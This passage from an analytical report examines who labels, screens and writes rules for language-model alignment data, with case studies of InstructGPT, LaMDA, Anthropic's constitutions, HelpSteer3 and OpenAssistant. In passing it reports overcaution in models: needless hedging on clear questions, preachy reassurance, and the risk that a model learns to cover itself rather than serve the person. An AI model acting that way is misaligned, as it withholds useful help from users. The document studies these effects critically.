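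In use, LaMDA drafted several replies and discarded any with too low a predicted safety score. It ranked the rest by how sensible, specific and interesting they were likely to seem, with sensibleness counting three times as much as each of the other two. The safety raters therefore mainly influenced what LaMDA would not say. If they had disliked frank talk about alcohol, the filter would have removed frank replies. They also had some influence over style, because Google used the predicted safety and quality ratings to select 800,000 turns of dialogue from 2.5 million and trained LaMDA to imitate them.

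The same distinction applies to the Kenyan workers in TIME magazine's 2023 report about OpenAI, who labeled toxic text for a filter rather than ranking a chatbot's answers. The report is important evidence about who did some of the industry's most unpleasant work and about the industry's use of outsourcing companies in Africa. But it isn't evidence that ChatGPT learned its English, tone or opinions from Kenyan labelers. Showing that would require records of who ranked its answers or wrote its demonstrations.

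Anthropic trained its assistant on workers' choices between two responses. Workers chose the better response in helpfulness tasks and the worse one in red-teaming tasks. The paper's datasets contain about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. The regular workers received the high-priority tasks, while the general workers mostly did red teaming. The survey of 28 people is therefore a better guide to whose idea of "helpful" the assistant learned, and the survey of 115 is a better guide to whose idea of "harmful" it learned.

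Even within one project, people doing different jobs can have reasons to judge the same text differently. For *HelpSteer3* (2025), a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, some annotators wrote feedback on a model's answers, and others edited the answers in response. When the two groups disagreed, the researchers checked samples and usually sided with the feedback writers. They suspected that editors had a reason to overlook serious faults, because fixing them meant more work. Someone comparing editors in one country with feedback writers in another could easily mistake the effect of that incentive for a cultural difference.

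### A recent dataset, country by country

The companion dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) breaks down its annotators by country for each type of task, one of the more useful recent disclosures. The table below gives some of the percentages. A dash means the published table shows nobody from that country, and 0.0 means some annotators came from there but made up less than 0.05%.

| Country | General | STEM | Coding | Multilingual |
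|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.8 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| Philippines | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.2 | – |
| India | 2.8 | 2.5 | 19.9 | 0.2 |
| Palestine | – | – | 4.7 | – |
| Bangladesh | – | – | 3.2 | – |
| China | – | – | – | 12.9 |
| South Korea | 0.0 | – | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Benin | – | – | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Kenya | – | – | – | 0.6 |
| Nigeria | – | – | – | 0.6 |

A single list of countries would have hidden most of these differences between tasks. India supplied a fifth of the coding annotators but under 3% of those on general tasks, which probably include most of the questions about manners, family or personal advice. Bangladeshis and Palestinians appear only under coding. NVIDIA could truthfully have said that its annotators came from dozens of countries, without showing that many of those countries supplied annotators for coding but none for general tasks.

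The African figures suggest that a buyer's needs determine who gets work. Benin, with about 14 million people, has more than three times the share of Kenya or Nigeria in the multilingual part, probably because its official language is French. *HelpSteer3* lists 13 languages that make up all of its multilingual feedback data, from Chinese (29.6%) to Vietnamese (2.0%). French is among them, but Hindi, Bengali, Arabic and Swahili are not. If the preference dataset used the same languages, a Kenyan could have joined its multilingual pool only by knowing one of the 13, and a Bangladeshi could not have judged answers in Bengali.

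This differs from a platform banning a country, although the published result could look the same. A dash might mean that the vendor doesn't recruit in a place, that nobody there passed the tests, or that the client never asked for a language spoken there. Someone trying to widen the pool of labelers would need to know which, because advertising in Nairobi won't help if the platform doesn't accept Kenyan accounts.

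The 0.0 entries also give a clue about the size of the workforce. If the percentages count people, any column with a 0.0 must cover more than 2,000 of them, since one person in 2,000 is 0.05%, which rounds to 0.1. Both the general-task and coding columns have such entries. If the percentages count work instead, a single occasional annotator could produce a 0.0 in a much smaller pool. It would help to specify in the table's heading which is counted, because the general-task workforce is fifty times the size of InstructGPT's if the percentages count people, but of unknown size if they count work.

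### What vendors and large developers withhold

Disclosure is difficult partly because a developer may never meet its labelers. In its ethics statement, the first *HelpSteer* (2023) reports that Scale AI contracted the annotators and set their pay according to the project, the expertise required and the local cost of living. It also describes support teams, moderated discussion channels and a hotline for complaints. These details show how the vendor treats its workers but don't identify anyone's country or background. The pay policy may still affect who is hired, because if pay follows the local cost of living, a buyer with a tight budget has a reason to prefer labelers in cheaper places.

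Sometimes even the buyer of labels doesn't know who produced them. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset for training systems to check facts, relied on 25 annotators from the company Appen. The paper reports their average age (42) and gender (16 women and 9 men), but Appen did not share their locations or nationalities with the researchers. The dataset isn't alignment data, but the same arrangement with a vendor would leave a chatbot's developer just as uninformed. A client can avoid this by requiring the information in the contract before work begins, when it has the most bargaining power.

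*AVeriTeC* includes a table of countries, headed by the United States with 1,937 entries and India with 536. The table counts locations that appear in the dataset, not annotators, of whom there were only 25. A hurried reader could easily mistake these counts for the labelers' nationalities.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities check large commercial developers more systematically in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each company on 100 indicators of whether it discloses particular information. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first edition, in October 2023, assessed 10 developers. One indicator was whether the developer disclosed the wages it paid for data labor, the human work of producing and labeling data.

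For the second edition, the researchers also collected information from the companies directly. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025) reports that each developer released new information relevant to an average of 16.6 indicators. Data labor was still one of the areas where most or all developers were opaque, as it had been in the first edition. Companies revealed a good deal about other subjects when asked, so a lack of requests doesn't explain their silence about data labor. They may have regarded their labeling operations as a trade secret, or have bought the work from vendors that kept the details.

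*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, covers 13 companies. Overall scores fell, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. This edition was the first to revise the original indicators, so some of the fall may come from the new criteria rather than greater secrecy. Stanford HAI attributes a company's openness mainly to its own priorities, since the industry has little incentive either way.

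Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, that submitted reports on their own models. The index team prepared the reports for the other six, among them Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. A company that leaves a question blank in its own report has presumably chosen to, but a blank in one of the team's reports could also mean that the team missed something. The models covered, such as OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, are no longer their developers' latest, and a company may well use a different pool of labelers for each new model.

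An index score is also a poor substitute for a demographic table. A developer could earn a point for disclosing wages without reporting its labelers' nationalities. The score is most useful here for finding the underlying report, which may contain the demographic numbers.

Surveys of the wider workforce don't fully fill the gap, and the groups behind them tend to have a stake in the answers. Scale AI, which sells labeling work and benefits if that work looks attractive, hosts a survey of US annotators by Oxford Economics. Another survey, of 160 US data workers, comes from an advocacy group and a union, which benefits if the work looks in need of reform. These interests don't discredit either survey, but they are a reason to check how each found its respondents. Even a random sample of 160 people would have a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points. Both surveys cover only the United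 States, so they can't describe an international workforce like NVIDIA's, let alone identify who labeled data for a particular model.

### What a good disclosure contains

Researchers have already designed templates for this kind of record. Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018, describe the people who annotated a dataset separately from the people whose language it contains. That separation would prevent the confusion over *AVeriTeC*'s table of countries. CrowdWorkSheets, a framework from 2022, is a way for dataset makers to explain how they chose their annotators and platform, and how they dealt with disagreement. Neither template was designed for RLHF, so a developer using one should also state what each group's labels were used to train.

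A small project can disclose its labelers' backgrounds well. For *GENDIS* (2026), a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria, researchers hired three annotators from each country to label that country's comments. They reported each team's gender split, ages and education, along with the pay rates and how they set them. Eight of the nine annotators volunteered their background information. The researchers filled in the ninth person's details from their own knowledge and said so.

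For alignment data, the pools above suggest the following minimum.

| What to publish | Why a reader needs it | Who has published something like it |
|---|---|---|
| Each group's job, and what its labels trained | A filter and a reward model affect answers differently | Thoppilan and colleagues |
| How many people worked and how many answered the survey | Sets the lowest and highest possible value of every figure | Ganguli and colleagues |
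| Each recruitment channel's share of the work | One channel may supply most of the data | Bai, Jones and colleagues |
| Location for each type of task | Coders' countries reveal little about who judged advice | *HelpSteer3-Preference* |
| Entry rules | Separates the developer's choices from who happened to apply | DeepMind, for Sparrow |
| Pay rates and whether workers earn by the task or hour | Piece rates can shift work toward the fastest people | *GENDIS* |
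| Every option on the form, even those nobody chose | Reveals who had no accurate answer available | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* |

Developers could collect all of these items at little expense at the start of a project, but several become impossible to collect later, when contractors have moved on and nobody can find out who did what.

The serious objection to disclosure is privacy. *GENDIS* reports team totals instead of individual profiles because people in such small groups would be easy to identify. But each team had only one man, so anyone who knows the Kenyan team can identify its male annotator. Reporting the three teams together, as six women and three men, would have protected him better but would have hidden how similar the teams were.

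Developers can publish useful findings about their labelers without publishing individual profiles. A vendor could give each labeler a random number, attach it to both the survey answers and the labels, and keep the list of names to itself. The developer could then test whether people from different backgrounds ranked the same model responses differently, and publish the result with the size of each group. People with unusual combinations of traits could still be identified from the numbered records, so the developer would have to restrict who sees them.

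## Counting the people who write demonstrations and rules

Most published figures describe labelers, and developers usually disclose less about the people who write demonstrations and rules. Yet one writer can have far more influence than one labeler, because developers use models to expand a few written pages into many thousands of training examples.

### How much InstructGPT's contractors wrote

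OpenAI's contractors wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 prompts in InstructGPT's supervised training data, or 89%, and customers supplied the rest. Contractors wrote 20% of the prompts used to train the reward model and none of those used in reinforcement learning.

The contractors wrote fewer separate instructions than the figure of 11,295 suggests. For some prompts, a contractor wrote one instruction, such as judging the sentiment of a tweet, along with several sample queries and answers. The researchers then built several prompts from it by sampling different sets of the queries. Ouyang and colleagues don't report how many original instructions there were. If every instruction had yielded five prompts, there would have been about 2,300 instructions.

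The answers were also short, and half of those written for contractors' prompts had 18 tokens or fewer. Multiplying the number of demonstrations by their average lengths gives about 620,000 tokens, or roughly 470,000 words, including examples held out for validation. That is about 12,000 words each if split evenly among 40 people.

Very little of this text dealt with contested questions. Contractors tagged about 40 of the supervised training prompts (0.3%) as asking for a moral judgment and about 115 (0.9%) as containing sensitive content. These numbers are rough because the tags changed during the project and not every prompt got every tag. Even so, a handful of people could have written all the demonstrations of how to answer a moral question.

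### Seed tasks, hand-written examples and a staff contest

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) deliberately multiplied a small set of human-written tasks. The researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and an example. They repeatedly showed GPT-3 eight tasks, six of them written by people, and had it produce more. After filtering out near-duplicates, they had about 52,000 instructions, or about 300 for each seed task.

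Stanford's Alpaca model used the same method, but its developers generated the data with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which, as Ziems and colleagues point out, had already been instruction-tuned. Alpaca therefore had two hidden groups of contributors: members of one university lab, who partly shaped its range of tasks, and the people who trained GPT-3.5, who partly shaped how it answers.

In *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested how few demonstrations a model needs. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, 750 of which came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. They wrote the prompts and answers for another 200 themselves, drawing on their own interests and those of their friends. They aimed for a uniform tone and often began their answers by acknowledging the question. Adding 30 multi-turn dialogues, ten of them written from scratch, raised the share of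 excellent replies from 45% to 76% in a small test of live conversations.

The researchers' explanation is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and that demonstrations mainly teach it which style and format to use. If so, a small group of writers could easily change whether a model mentions Bangladeshi marriage customs when someone asks for wedding advice, though they are unlikely to change the model's knowledge of those customs.

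Databricks, a data company, had its own staff write Dolly's training data. It held a contest in March and April 2023, with prizes for the employees who contributed the most, and collected about 15,000 prompts and answers. The company credited "more than 5,000" employees, which would mean about three examples each. But it gave the same figure for its entire workforce at the time, so fewer may have taken part. The prizes also make it likely that a few employees wrote much of the data. According to the dataset's documentation, its subject matter may reflect the makeup of the company's staff.

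### OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset produced by a much larger pool. More than 13,500 volunteers took part in writing and rating messages in 35 languages, playing both the user and the assistant. They wrote 152,867 messages, or about 11 per volunteer, and the dataset's other 8,576 messages are synthetic.

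The project surveyed its contributors through an announcement on Discord, a chat platform, and got 270 answers, about 2% of the pool. The median age was 26. The paper reports that 89.1% were men, but no whole number out of 270 gives that percentage, so a few people probably skipped the question. Because so few contributors answered, the share of men in the whole pool could in principle be anywhere from about 2% to almost 100%. The paper still applies the 89.1% to "the annotators" as a whole, and Ziems and colleagues repeat it that way.

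The survey may describe the people who wrote most of the data better than it describes the volunteers as a whole. Kilcher and colleagues expected active contributors, who wrote more of the messages, to be more likely to answer. The website encouraged heavy use with points and leaderboards. A chart in the paper shows that a few "power users" supplied a significant proportion of the dataset, but the text doesn't give a percentage. The released messages carry anonymous contributor IDs, so anyone can calculate the effective number of authors.

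Publicity also affected who joined, and therefore the mix of languages in the data. English was the most common language because the project began among English-speaking programmers. The researchers attribute the large amount of Spanish to promotion by prominent figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community, including Carlos Santana.

The website's layout may also have influenced the writing. The guidelines told volunteers to keep replies concise, but the page where they typed them had a progress bar that encouraged longer ones. Someone who found the resulting model wordy could easily mistake the progress bar's effect for the volunteers' own habits.

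### Who wrote Anthropic's rules

Even fewer people write the rules, and developers have not always identified them. The paper that introduced Anthropic's first constitution has 51 authors and a detailed statement of their contributions. According to Bai and colleagues, the main ideas came from Jared Kaplan, who discussed them with three colleagues, and Yuntao Bai designed and ran most of the experiments. The statement also lists who managed the computing cluster and who drafted the paper, but not who wrote the principles.

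The paper prints the principles in full, so readers can check claims about them. Ziems and colleagues trace the 2022 constitution to Western sources, including the United Nations' declaration on human rights and the OECD, but neither is cited or quoted in the printed list. Their description fits better with a later list that Anthropic published in 2023, which did draw on the UN declaration. The 2022 list's influences are less formal and include a "sensitive friend or therapist", Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi.

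Anthropic is much more open about who wrote the current document. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors. Askell wrote most of the text, and Carlsmith wrote significant parts of many sections, including those on honesty and concentrations of power. Chris Olah drafted much of the material on Claude's nature, and Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky also contributed. The acknowledgements name 38 more Anthropic employees, nearly all for feedback, for a total of 43.

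The author line also lists "several Claude models". Askell and colleagues explain that these models commented on drafts and in many cases wrote first-draft text for the human authors. The models had learned from earlier rules, labelers and pretraining text, so some of the current wording may come from people no author list could include. Askell and colleagues don't specify in the acknowledgements which passages the models first drafted.

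Seventeen people outside Anthropic gave detailed comments on Claude's constitution. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, counted fifteen when the document came out, so Anthropic has since added two. The list gives names but no occupations, apart from the titles of two Catholic clergymen. Willison found that one is a pastor in Los Altos, California, with a master's degree in computer science and mathematics, and the other is an Irish bishop with a background in moral theology.

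At least six of the seventeen commenters, including the philosopher Will MacAskill and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, are known for work on AI risk or the long-term future. Carlsmith and Karnofsky come from the same field. These commenters may have been well placed to find weak arguments in the draft but less likely to notice assumptions they shared with its authors. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it will probably consult experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields on future versions, but doesn't mention countries, languages or faiths.

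The InstructGPT paper thanks OpenAI's labelers by name but reports their backgrounds only as percentages. Readers of the constitution, by contrast, know who wrote much of it and can look into those people's views. Sibarium (2026) profiled the ethicists behind it for the conservative Washington Free Beacon, under a headline quoting one view of morality, *'I Don't Think Morality Is Objective'*. Readers may disagree with Sibarium about how troubling that view is, but they couldn't have the same argument about InstructGPT's labelers, because OpenAI didn't publish who made which judgment.

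OpenAI calls its equivalent document the Model Spec and has sought public input on it. Carlsmith thinks the difference in name matters little. Readers can ask who drafted either document, who commented on it, who had the final say and whether a model wrote any of the text.

### Doctors as authors

Some subjects require writers with specialist training. For *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of how models handle conversations about health, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about 185 criteria per physician. A criterion might award points for telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. A model grades answers against the criteria, so a criterion written by one physician can apply to every model tested.

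OpenAI has also used clinicians to change ChatGPT's behavior directly. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that more than 170 clinicians, from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, helped with topics such as psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on the chatbot. They wrote ideal answers, rated the answers of different models and gave general advice.

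Members of both groups had practiced in 60 countries. This count may overstate the groups' geographic breadth, because a doctor who trained in Lagos and works in Boston could count toward two countries, and most of a group could work in a single country. The share of doctors practicing in each country would be more informative.

When several clinicians rated the same mental health answers, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. How much better than chance this is depends on how often they approved of an answer. Two people who each approved half the answers at random would agree 50% of the time, but if each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, which is only slightly below 71%. In either case, the clinicians disagreed a good deal about what a distressed person should hear, despite their training, and a model trained on one clinician's ideal answer learns that clinician's view.

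### One rule, from sentence to answer

In the first constitution, Bai and colleagues used 16 principles for rewriting answers and another 16 for comparing them. The comparison principles total only about 350 words, or one word for roughly every 520 comparisons made with them.

| What people wrote | What models produced from it | Average per item |
|---|---|---|
| 175 seed tasks (*Self-Instruct*) | About 52,000 instructions | 300 |
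| 16 comparison principles (Bai and colleagues) | 182,831 comparisons | 11,427 |
| 16 rewriting principles (Bai and colleagues) | 731,324 rewritten answers | 45,708 |

One of the rewriting principles was to make the answer more like what "a thoughtful, empathetic, caring, sensitive friend or therapist would say". The model rewrote each answer four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time, so it applied this one at least once for about 23% of the prompts. The people who wrote the principle assumed that a therapist was a good model of how to care for someone, where others might have chosen a grandmother, an imam or a village elder.

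The rewriting model then filled in what the sentence left out, using what it had learned from pretraining and from crowdworkers' judgments of helpfulness, many of which came from Americans.

Next, the researchers trained a new model on the rewrites and had it write both answers for each comparison. A labeling model then chose between them, so it could only pick answers from a model that had already learned this manner. The comparison principles don't mention therapists, but several favor answers that are thoughtful, respectful or friendly.

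The researchers also changed how strongly every principle counted, without rewording any of them, by limiting the labeling model's confidence. When that model reasoned step by step before choosing, it assigned nearly all the probability to one answer, and the resulting chat model gave extreme responses. The researchers therefore kept the probabilities between 40% and 60%. Under the reward model's formula, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4, whereas 99% would correspond to 4.6.

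The finished model's answers show the therapist's manner but also include details that no principle contains. When asked what to do about feeling depressed, it expressed sympathy and suggested a doctor, therapy and medication. It also recommended a Reddit forum and gave the phone number of an American suicide hotline, which would be useless to most people in Nairobi or Dhaka. The number must have come from pretraining or from human data.

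For comparison, the researchers trained a second model on human judgments of harm. It gave an American child-abuse hotline in reply to another question, so the American default wasn't peculiar to the constitutional method. The therapist's tone may not come entirely from that one principle either. Testing this would require training another model without that sentence and comparing it with the original. Bai and colleagues varied the number of principles, which made no significant difference to harmlessness scores, but they didn't test what each one contributed.

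Too much training made the model reassure users when it didn't fit. When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one version firmly rejected the idea, then told the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The researchers reworded some principles to discourage preachy or overwrought answers. From reading samples, they thought the behavior improved, but they didn't measure it.

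Another example shows a model's addition more clearly because the paper prints each step. A user asked how to steal from a grocery store. After three rewrites, the answer described theft as illegal and suggested food banks. In the fourth critique, the model wrote that "the frank discussion of illegality may be too intense for young children", and its next version left out the law. That critique probably came from a principle about content unsuitable for young children. The authors had assumed that a child might be reading, but the model added the idea that a child shouldn't hear that stealing is illegal.

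Shorter rules leave more for the model to fill in. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tried training with a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They concluded that general and specific principles both have value. Someone writing a general principle doesn't have to foresee every case, but the model must then work out what is best for humanity from what it has already learned.

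Anthropic's current constitution relies heavily on the model's judgment, which it tries to guide by giving reasons. One of its examples is close to the therapist case. Askell and colleagues worry that the effects of a rule to always recommend professional help with emotional topics, even when this doesn't serve the person, would spread beyond those topics. Claude might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. If they are right, an author's mistake about one subject can alter a model's behavior on many others, which would be another reason to look closely at a small author pool.

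### Are small teams a good idea?

Carlsmith (2026), speaking for himself at Yale Law School, acknowledged that "a very small number of people" write these documents, with input from many colleagues. He also gave a good argument for a central document. In a large company, different teams may each decide part of a model's behavior without anyone checking whether the parts fit together. Writing one document forces people to notice when a demand for honesty conflicts with a demand for kindness. Collecting thousands of separate judgments would not easily do the same, because a reward model averages contradictions without anyone having to resolve them.

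A small team can also be easier to hold responsible. Carlsmith argues that if a company must publish its constitution and any changes to it, the public can object when the company removes a safeguard. Anonymous preference data doesn't give the public that chance. Bai and colleagues similarly argue that tens of thousands of labels reveal little about a developer's aims, even when they are public, because nobody can summarize their combined effect. Expertise is another advantage on questions with right answers, such as how drugs interact, where a random sample of the public would give poor advice.

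None of this makes the authors representative. Hiring more labelers from more places can dilute one group's outlook, but inviting more people to comment on a constitution doesn't, because the authors can ignore their advice. The 2022 paper recommended adapting principles to the place where a model is used. The current constitution applies to Anthropic's general models everywhere, but companies and users can adjust some behaviors.

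People who disagree with the rules also have limited ways to change them. The blogger thezvi begins *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* with how and when the document will be amended, which he calls the first question to ask about any constitution. Anthropic promises revisions and invites feedback, but its employees decide what to do with the feedback. Users can switch to another company, though Carlsmith counts only three or four at the frontier. Carlsmith would prefer oversight by elected governments to reliance on focus groups or selected experts. He adds that even full American democratic control would leave out most of the people affected, who live elsewhere.

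Critics who look only at the text may also be arguing about the wrong thing. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* argues that much of the wording is deliberately hedged, so a great deal depends on a training process that Anthropic has barely described. Carlsmith concedes that in many cases the constitution doesn't tell a reader what Claude will do. Two companies could adopt the same constitution and get different models, and the engineers who turned it into training data would be responsible for the difference.

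Mistakes in a rule are easier to correct than mistakes in labels. A developer can edit a sentence and have a model regenerate the comparisons, whereas changing what a pool of labelers rewards means collecting new labels. Outsiders can test edits too, because Anthropic has released the constitution for anyone to use or alter. A researcher in Nairobi could rewrite the passage on emotional support, train a copy of an open model on each version, and have local readers compare the answers. The results wouldn't show exactly how Claude would change, but they would give Anthropic something more specific to respond to than a complaint that too few people wrote the constitution.

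## Checking how screening and instructions narrow a pool

Most labelers pass a test before they start and then work from written instructions. InstructGPT's labelers included at least ten nationalities, but OpenAI chose them partly for agreeing with its researchers and then told them what to look for in an answer. Such a team can look demographically varied and still judge answers much as its employer would.

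### InstructGPT's four tests

OpenAI wanted labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs. Ouyang and colleagues assessed candidates on four criteria:

1. Agreement on sensitive content. The researchers flagged prompts and outputs that could provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental and political text. Candidates flagged the same material, and the researchers measured how often the two matched.
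2. Agreement on rankings. Candidates ranked several outputs by overall quality, and the researchers compared the results with their own.
3. Sensitive demonstrations. Candidates answered a few prompts that needed a nuanced reply, and the researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7.
4. Self-reported range. Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

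The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% for the two agreement tests and 6 out of 7 for the demonstrations, then made the final choice by judgment. They don't report how many people applied or who failed.

OpenAI wanted a team that could collectively recognize sensitive content in many areas, but for legal reasons it couldn't hire people by demographic traits. The fourth criterion instead used candidates' comfort with identifying such content. Comfort is a weak substitute for membership in a group, since someone can feel confident about spotting insults to Muslims without knowing which ones Muslims find hurtful. The other three criteria scored candidates against the researchers' own judgment. A candidate lost marks for ignoring a joke that the researchers had flagged, and also for flagging a remark about religion that they hadn't flagged.

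Cutoffs like these can change a pool's outlook without changing its nationalities. In an invented example, all the candidates are Bangladeshi. A fifth of them would agree with the researchers on 80% of items, and the rest on 70%. On a 40-item test with a pass mark of 75%, 84% of the first group and 31% of the second would pass. The first group would then make up 40% of those who pass, or 65% if candidates must pass two such tests. A developer can check for this by keeping failed candidates' answers and comparing them with passing candidates' answers on contested items.

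Meta screened labelers more strictly for *Llama 2* (2023). Candidates first took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. They then had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of answers in a test covering sensitive topics, and to match the team's preferences on at least 27 of 31 questions (87%). Finally, they wrote answers for Meta's staff to grade. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, found no figures for the number of these labelers or their demographics, and no further details in Meta's later work. It also questions whether the tests applied to people who supplied preference comparisons or only to those who wrote demonstrations.

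Other projects have used similar tests. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgments, 70 crowdworkers had to score at least 90% against the research team's answers. *PLLuM* (2025), on a family of Polish models, reports a pilot round in which annotators rated and ranked 100 samples with set answers. The developers then gave every controversial, toxic or adversarial prompt to annotators from one institute, NASK. A demographic table of all PLLuM's annotators would therefore be a poor guide to who judged those prompts.

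For Anthropic's early assistant, Bai, Jones and colleagues chose crowdworkers by their writing rather than by agreement. They reviewed the roughly 20 workers who had supplied about 80% of the data and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. Workers mostly used their own idea of "helpful" and "harmful", although the researchers told them that lying isn't helpful. Selecting for writing can also narrow a pool, since it favors people who write fluently in English.

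When Anthropic's researchers later labeled about 320 of the same comparisons, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The largest reward model, trained on the workers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. So some of the disagreement probably came from carelessness or individual quirks, which a reward model averages out, rather than from a difference in outlook.

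### What OpenAI told its labelers

While labelers were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in most cases, because that was what the researchers really cared about. The researchers had avoided this order in training because it would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request. The labelers' own values presumably stayed the same, so their rankings can't show which of the three they personally thought most important.

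Under the published instructions, a good answer also shows international awareness. It shouldn't assume that "football" means American football or that "the president" is the American one. Such advice is a simple way to correct a cultural default, because an American labeler can follow it as easily as a Bangladeshi one. But it only works for defaults that the people writing the instructions notice, and they can more easily overlook norms about how frankly to disagree with a mother-in-law than the meaning of "football." The published excerpt comes from the final evaluations, so labelers may not have had the same advice while producing the training data.

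For borderline cases, OpenAI told labelers to choose the output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. This gave some influence to their own preferences, but only those about customer service.

One instruction to labelers may have had an unintended effect on InstructGPT, which often hedged when a question had a fairly clear answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the hedging came partly from their instruction to reward epistemic humility, meaning honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. They didn't test this by training a second model without that instruction. Still, someone who knew only the labelers' nationalities might easily have attributed the hedging to Filipino politeness.

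Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) warn in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that safety labels collected without precise instructions can make a model overly cautious or judgmental. At OpenAI, they instead had a language model grade answers against a list of rules, using only a small amount of human data. A model trained with these grades scored 97.1 on a measure of safety behavior, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human feedback.

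Published guidelines can also specify whose point of view to adopt. For *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), annotators judged 2,000 chatbot responses assuming the user was in Northern America or Western Europe. A Kenyan annotator following this rule would have to guess what would harm someone in those regions. These labels were for evaluation rather than training, but a developer could give the same instruction to people ranking answers for training. A table of their nationalities would then be very misleading about whose point of view the rankings reflect.

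Under the guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, labelers are supposed to justify each ranking in 10 to 50 words, which may let the developer see what standard they applied. In the multilingual part, the tasks they are supposed to skip include those with a substantial amount of text in a language other than English or the one assigned. A labeler working in French would presumably skip a Senegalese user's prompt if half of it were in Wolof. Such rules can remove some users' prompts from the data even when the labelers would have understood them.

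### Tests on labelers who had not trained the model

OpenAI hired a second group of labelers to check whether InstructGPT suited only the labelers who had helped train it. The second group came from the same vendors but took no screening test and produced no training data. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labelers did. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training group.

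Agreement rates alone don't show whether screening made the training group more alike, because they depend on the items as well as the people. Labelers agree more easily when one answer is clearly better. Members of each group can also agree with one another at a high rate while the two groups disagree sharply. If 87% of one group prefer answer A and 87% of the other prefer answer B, two people from the same group would agree 77% of the time, and two people from different groups only 23%.

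In a second test, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups. They trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested how well the models predicted the fifth group's choices. Accuracy was 69.6% for labelers left out of training and 72.4% for those included. This small drop is good evidence that the reward models had learned more than the quirks of individual labelers.

Neither test provides much evidence about other cultures. The new labelers came from the same vendors, and so the same labor market, as the old ones. GPT-3 also often failed to follow the instruction at all, so people with very different values could agree that InstructGPT was better.

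The five-group test probably didn't separate nationalities either. If a team of 40 included four Bangladeshis and the researchers split it at random into five equal groups, all four would land in the same group only 0.4% of the time. In almost every split, the reward model would train on some Bangladeshis' choices before predicting those of others. Leaving out one country at a time would be a harder and more informative test.

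Overall accuracy can also look high despite a large drop on the questions where culture matters most. Labelers tagged 6.9% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model as containing sensitive content and 1.1% as asking for a moral judgment. If accuracy on the sensitive prompts had been 20 points lower for the people left out, their overall accuracy would have been only 1.4 points lower.

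### When authors copy the examples

Instructions usually include examples, and crowdworkers tend to imitate them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues studied the instructions for 14 language-understanding datasets. On average, 73% of the examples given to crowdworkers followed the same word pattern, as did about 60% of the items the workers then wrote. For Quoref, a reading comprehension dataset, just over a third of the examples asked for the name of someone or something, and so did more than half of the finished questions.

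To check whether the patterns simply suited the tasks, the researchers had ten graduate students write questions for two of the datasets, with and without examples in the instructions. With examples, 68% of the questions about duration used "how long", compared with 38% without them. For the other dataset, 32% of the questions asked for a name with examples, compared with 8% without. Although only ten people took part, the differences are large.

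The researchers also trained models only on questions that followed the pattern. On the six datasets where they tried two sizes of the language model T5, scores on other questions were 16% lower for the smaller model and 8% lower for the larger one. Current models are far bigger, so they may be less affected by the pattern.

Geva and colleagues found that models learn the habits of individual authors, but shared instructions make authors write more alike, so even a large effective number of authors could overstate a pool's variety. If the only sample reply to a grieving person recommends a counselor, authors in Manila and Dhaka may both recommend one. A developer can look for this by searching the demonstrations for phrases from the guidelines. Parmar and colleagues suggest building a varied collection of examples and showing each author a different random sample.

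### Asking for an opinion or the application of a rule

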